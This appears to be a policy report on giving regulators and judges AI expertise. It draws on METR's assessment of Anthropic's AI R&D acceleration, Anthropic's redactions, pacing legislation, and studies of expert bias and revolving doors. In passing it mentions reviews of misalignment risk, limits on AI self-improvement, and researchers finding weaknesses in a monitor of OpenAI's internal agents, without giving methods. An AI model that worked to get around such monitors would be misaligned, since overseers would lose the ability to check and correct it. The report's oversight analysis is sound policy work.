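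Courts will have to decide whether a developer was careless. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every safety law. On the economic view of accident law, a judge would compare the cost of a missing safeguard with the expected harm. If a model allegedly helped someone make a weapon, the cost of the safeguard may be easy to find, but the probability of harm is a research question.

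Judges also have to rule on AI evidence with little guidance. Law360 reports that the federal project to write rules for it has met with concerns about the burden on litigators, the slowness of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. Draft Rule 707, on machine-generated evidence, is on hold. A clear rule would leave judges less discretion, so they would need less expertise. Without one, each trial judge has to work out what to ask about a facial recognition match, and two judges may ask different questions.

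The hardest decisions for bodies that govern advanced AI exist so far only in proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. The government could block risky training runs, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the methods that make the model behave as intended.

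An official enforcing such a law would have to decide what counts as a much stronger model, and whether the danger justifies a delay that could make a company lose its lead. The company could then sue. Since courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, a generalist judge might make the final decision on what "much stronger" means.

Anthropic, the company proposing these rules, has a stake in them. After Amodei published his first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

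### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In May 2026, it found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, METR criticised the sample size, wording and coarse questions of a survey on the use of the models. A generalist who had taken a good statistics course could find faults like these if given the survey.

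METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff, who spent eleven weeks inside the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

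The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores. METR estimates that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how companies prepare models for tests, which few short courses would cover.

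*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that public scores alone could fit a single jump in ability with otherwise steady progress, but the scores of unreleased models rule that out. Without access to those scores, expertise had not been enough to predict the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected it to be substantial, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

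Access also exposed a gap between Anthropic's public and private reports. The public version of the August report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2. Training in statistics would help an official ask for the private estimate, but not work it out from the public report.

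METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones.

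Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. A regulator with only the published version could check the reasoning about benchmarks, but would have to take much of the rest on trust.

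*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review published in October, drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but redacted nothing. The company therefore removed more from the other review, for which METR had seen more. This is understandable, because deeper access exposes more trade secrets, but it makes the public record least complete for the most thorough outside check.

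The arrangement also depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic, so these weaknesses didn't come from fees.

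### Four ways to get the judgement

The table compares the four options. No study has compared them directly, so the entries are inferences from the cases in this report and from how each option works.

| Option | Cost | Speed | How fast the knowledge dates | Route for capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train generalists | Low per person | Days or weeks once a course exists | Statistics lasts for a career, facts about current models for months | Whoever chooses the topics and teachers |
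| Hire specialists | High every year, because companies want the same people | Months to recruit, then immediate | Slowly, if they keep doing research | Hopes of a job in industry, or loyalty to past colleagues |
| Call neutral advisers | Moderate for each case | Weeks or months | Fresh for each case | Dependence on companies for access and on donors for money |
| Use AI tools | Low per question | Minutes | With each new model, which needs fresh testing | The tool's maker may be a party to the case |

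Training is best suited to skills that stay useful, such as spotting a biased survey or asking what a company left out. It is a poor way to teach what the newest models can do. Even the JudgeGPT course's advice about which tasks to avoid may have become outdated within two years.

Hiring is expensive, and public bodies started with modest means. The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million. In 2024 the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When the European Commission set up its AI Office that year, it planned for about 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technologists. By comparison, METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026. The public bodies' budgets have changed since they started.

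A few neutral advisers can do a great deal. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came to 2.5 × 11 = 27.5 weeks of work, or about half a year for one person. But eleven weeks is 77 days, which is most or all of the wait that Amodei proposes and more than five times the wait that Anthropic has adopted, so advisers would need standing access before the wait began. Narrower jobs take less time. Two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, needed three weeks to find new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents.

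An adviser who works with several companies can compare them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such an adviser also becomes a target for attackers. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. For judges, the closest equivalent is an expert whom the court appoints and both sides can question. Federal judges can already appoint such experts, but none in Baye and Wright's antitrust sample did.

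AI tools are the cheapest and fastest option, but they create a conflict of interest. JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's models, so a judge who used it in a suit against OpenAI would be taking advice from the defendant's model. Comparing answers from rival companies' models would help in a dispute about one firm's conduct, but less where all the companies want the same result, such as a narrow reading of liability. An official using such a tool on a confidential risk report would also have to enter one company's secrets into a system that another company might run.

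Whether an agency trains its officials, hires specialists or takes outside advice, the person who signs an order to block a training run will probably be a generalist. That person has to follow the argument when specialists disagree, and so does a judge hearing the appeal. Some technical training is therefore useful even to a body with excellent staff and advisers.

### Expertise and bias in the same people

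People who know a field well usually have allies and favourite ideas in it. Danielle Li measured both the benefit of reviewers' expertise and the harm from their bias at the US National Institutes of Health, where committees of scientists score applications for research grants. An early draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), linked almost 100,000 applications to the reviewers on those committees. Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

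Good scientists attract more citations, so comparing applicants whom reviewers had cited with those they hadn't would mostly compare strong applicants with weak ones. Each committee has permanent members, who serve four years and have more influence, and temporary members, who come when needed. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who were cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. The difference shows the effect of having an influential reviewer who is close to the applicant's work, provided that permanent members don't cite better applicants than temporary members do.

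Each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, the same increase as an extra quarter of a standard deviation in quality. Reviewers also knew more about these applicants, and committees distinguished the strong from the weak more sharply. Treating the applicants as strangers would have removed both effects, and Li estimated that it would have lowered the quality of funded research, measured by later citations and publications, by 2 to 3%. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes slightly more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

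Li's model explains why a committee might listen to an expert it knows to be biased. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a project's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the expert can see it exactly, and the committee could get 6 by spending the money elsewhere. Without an expert, the committee spends it elsewhere, because the average project is worth only 5. An unbiased expert recommends projects above 6. An expert who values projects in their own field 2 points more recommends those above 4.

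The projects the biased expert recommends average 7, more than the 6 the committee would average without advice, so the committee should follow the advice. It then averages 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.6, compared with 6.8 with an unbiased expert. If the bias exceeds 4 points, the recommended projects average less than 6, and the committee does better to ignore the expert. To make this calculation, the committee has to know roughly how biased the expert is.

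Mistakes in awarding grants do less harm than mistakes in governing advanced AI could. The average award in Li's data was $1.7 million, and a poor project wastes about that much, whereas wrongly allowing a dangerous training run could do far more harm than wrongly delaying a safe one. Insiders could therefore improve decisions slightly on average and still make a few very harmful errors. Li also told the American Economic Association, for *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), that a field that looks like a club may put newcomers off.

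The hope of a future job is a different source of bias. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied more than a million applications to the US patent office, where many examiners leave to join law firms that file patents. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical unit, so examiners could not have just picked the easy ones. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, and 6.2 to 11% more to other firms in the same postal district as their later employer.

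The leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left also granted more patents to firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed did not. The extra grants seem to have gone to weaker inventions, since patents granted to an examiner's later employer received 21 to 27% fewer citations.

Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results don't justify banning examiners from such jobs, because the prospect of being hired may attract talented people to the office and make them work harder. The pattern also differs at other agencies. Studies of bank examiners have tended not to find capture, and law firms that defend companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission hire its tougher prosecutors. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) likewise finds that the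 case for and against such moves depends on the agency.

The two studies suggest that an agency can often use experts with strong views, but should worry more about those who want a job with the companies they assess. This is an inference, because neither study covers safety regulators. The concern about future jobs matters for AI because only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a specialist in government may see all of them as possible employers.

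METR's precaution of checking the work of someone who had held job talks would catch only part of the problem, because the patent examiners also favoured firms that never hired them. The risk is greater with secondments, because an employee on loan from an AI company knows which firm will be paying them in a year.

### Whose assumptions officials would learn

Officials could learn about AI from the companies that build it or from organisations that worry about it, and critics can object to either. The objection matters most in decisions where the evidence leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose a law limited progress to twice its historic rate, and an official had only METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 with its interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If we read the interval as a spread of belief, there is a chance of roughly 40% that the true rate is above 2. The official should act if

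(chance the limit is passed) × (harm from missing it) > (chance it is not) × (harm from a needless delay).

If there is a 40% chance of a breach, an official should act if missing it would be more than 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as bad as a needless delay. Technical training can improve the estimate of the chance, but it can't settle how the two harms compare, because that depends partly on values and partly on forecasts that experts dispute. A teacher's assumptions can therefore have the most influence on this comparison.

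Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that good choices can make the risks very small. An official who learned these views as background facts would consider delay very harmful. Mowshowitz objects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei asserts the claim about small risks without arguing for it. Mowshowitz himself expects that AI rapidly improving itself would probably kill everyone. An official who learned that view might rate a missed breach as 100 times worse than a delay, and would act whenever the chance of a breach was above about 1%.

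Teaching can push officials in either direction, as the Pakistani workshops on AI and on fairness activism did. The size of the effect on people who regulate AI companies is unknown.

The influence of AI companies is probably a more serious worry than that of safety organisations, though no study has compared them. The companies have more money, control access to the evidence, offer the best-paid jobs and profit directly from lenient rulings. Their influence could therefore lead to regulatory as well as ideological capture. Safety organisations sell no models, though their funding may depend on donors who consider AI dangerous. METR has not been uniformly alarmist, since it agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the July models was low.

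The two camps also overlap. In 2024 the US government chose Paul Christiano to lead AI safety at the institute that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He had worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR grew. A lecturer from a company and one from a safety organisation might therefore share many assumptions, including that very powerful AI is close. A course with real disagreement would also need people who doubt that prediction, and critics such as Karpf who distrust the companies' motives.

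### Designing courses and agencies

Courses should have several funders, so that none can close a course by leaving. The Manne program's donors backed an organiser whose views they knew, and the National Academies took the climate chapter offline after the government threatened their funding. A fee on all AI companies, at a rate set by law, could supplement public and charitable money. Nobody has compared courses that have one funder with courses that have several, so the benefit of mixed funding is an inference.

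The Pakistani workshops suggest that a one-sided course moves officials towards its side. Adding a teacher with the opposing view may only cancel the first teacher's influence, as in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, without leaving officials better informed. It should help if both teachers work from the same risk report, and if officials write down their estimate of the danger before either teacher argues about how much danger is acceptable. This too is an inference that a trial could test.

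Organisers who publish their syllabuses should also list what they left out. METR's list of evidence it could not describe is a useful example, because it shows readers where the gaps are. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, knowing a sponsor's motive does not protect the listener, so publication probably helps outside critics more than the officials being trained.

Assigning training places by lottery has the firmest support of these proposals. Lotteries in Pakistan produced the clearest evidence on training, while the studies of American judges left doubts about whether those who chose to attend already differed from the others. Half the applicants would take the course now, and the rest would take it after both groups were tested. Detecting a gain of d standard deviations requires about 16 / d² people in each group. An office of 140 people, split into two groups of 70, could reliably detect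 only gains of about half a standard deviation or more. Detecting a gain of 0.3 would take about 350 people in total, so agencies in several countries would have to pool their results.

Like the simulated pollution rules, the mock risk reports used in the test should have known flaws, with half exaggerating the danger and half understating it. Officials who had absorbed a company's assumptions would miss the understatements, and those who had absorbed a safety organisation's would miss the exaggerations.

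Agencies could assign cases to their specialists at random and have a second person check each decision thoroughly. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe supervisors at the patent office as mostly rubber-stamping decisions, which left even junior examiners with wide discretion. The study did not vary the strength of these checks, so it is an inference that stronger ones would have reduced the leniency it found.

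Anthropic decided what METR could see, and the public saw less. A law could let an agency's specialists read the unredacted evidence without the company's consent, and let a judge read it in private if the company appealed. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a more immediate step, a congressional subpoena to Anthropic for the full report. Wider access would give hackers more places to look for the companies' secrets, so the agencies would have to spend some of their budgets on security.
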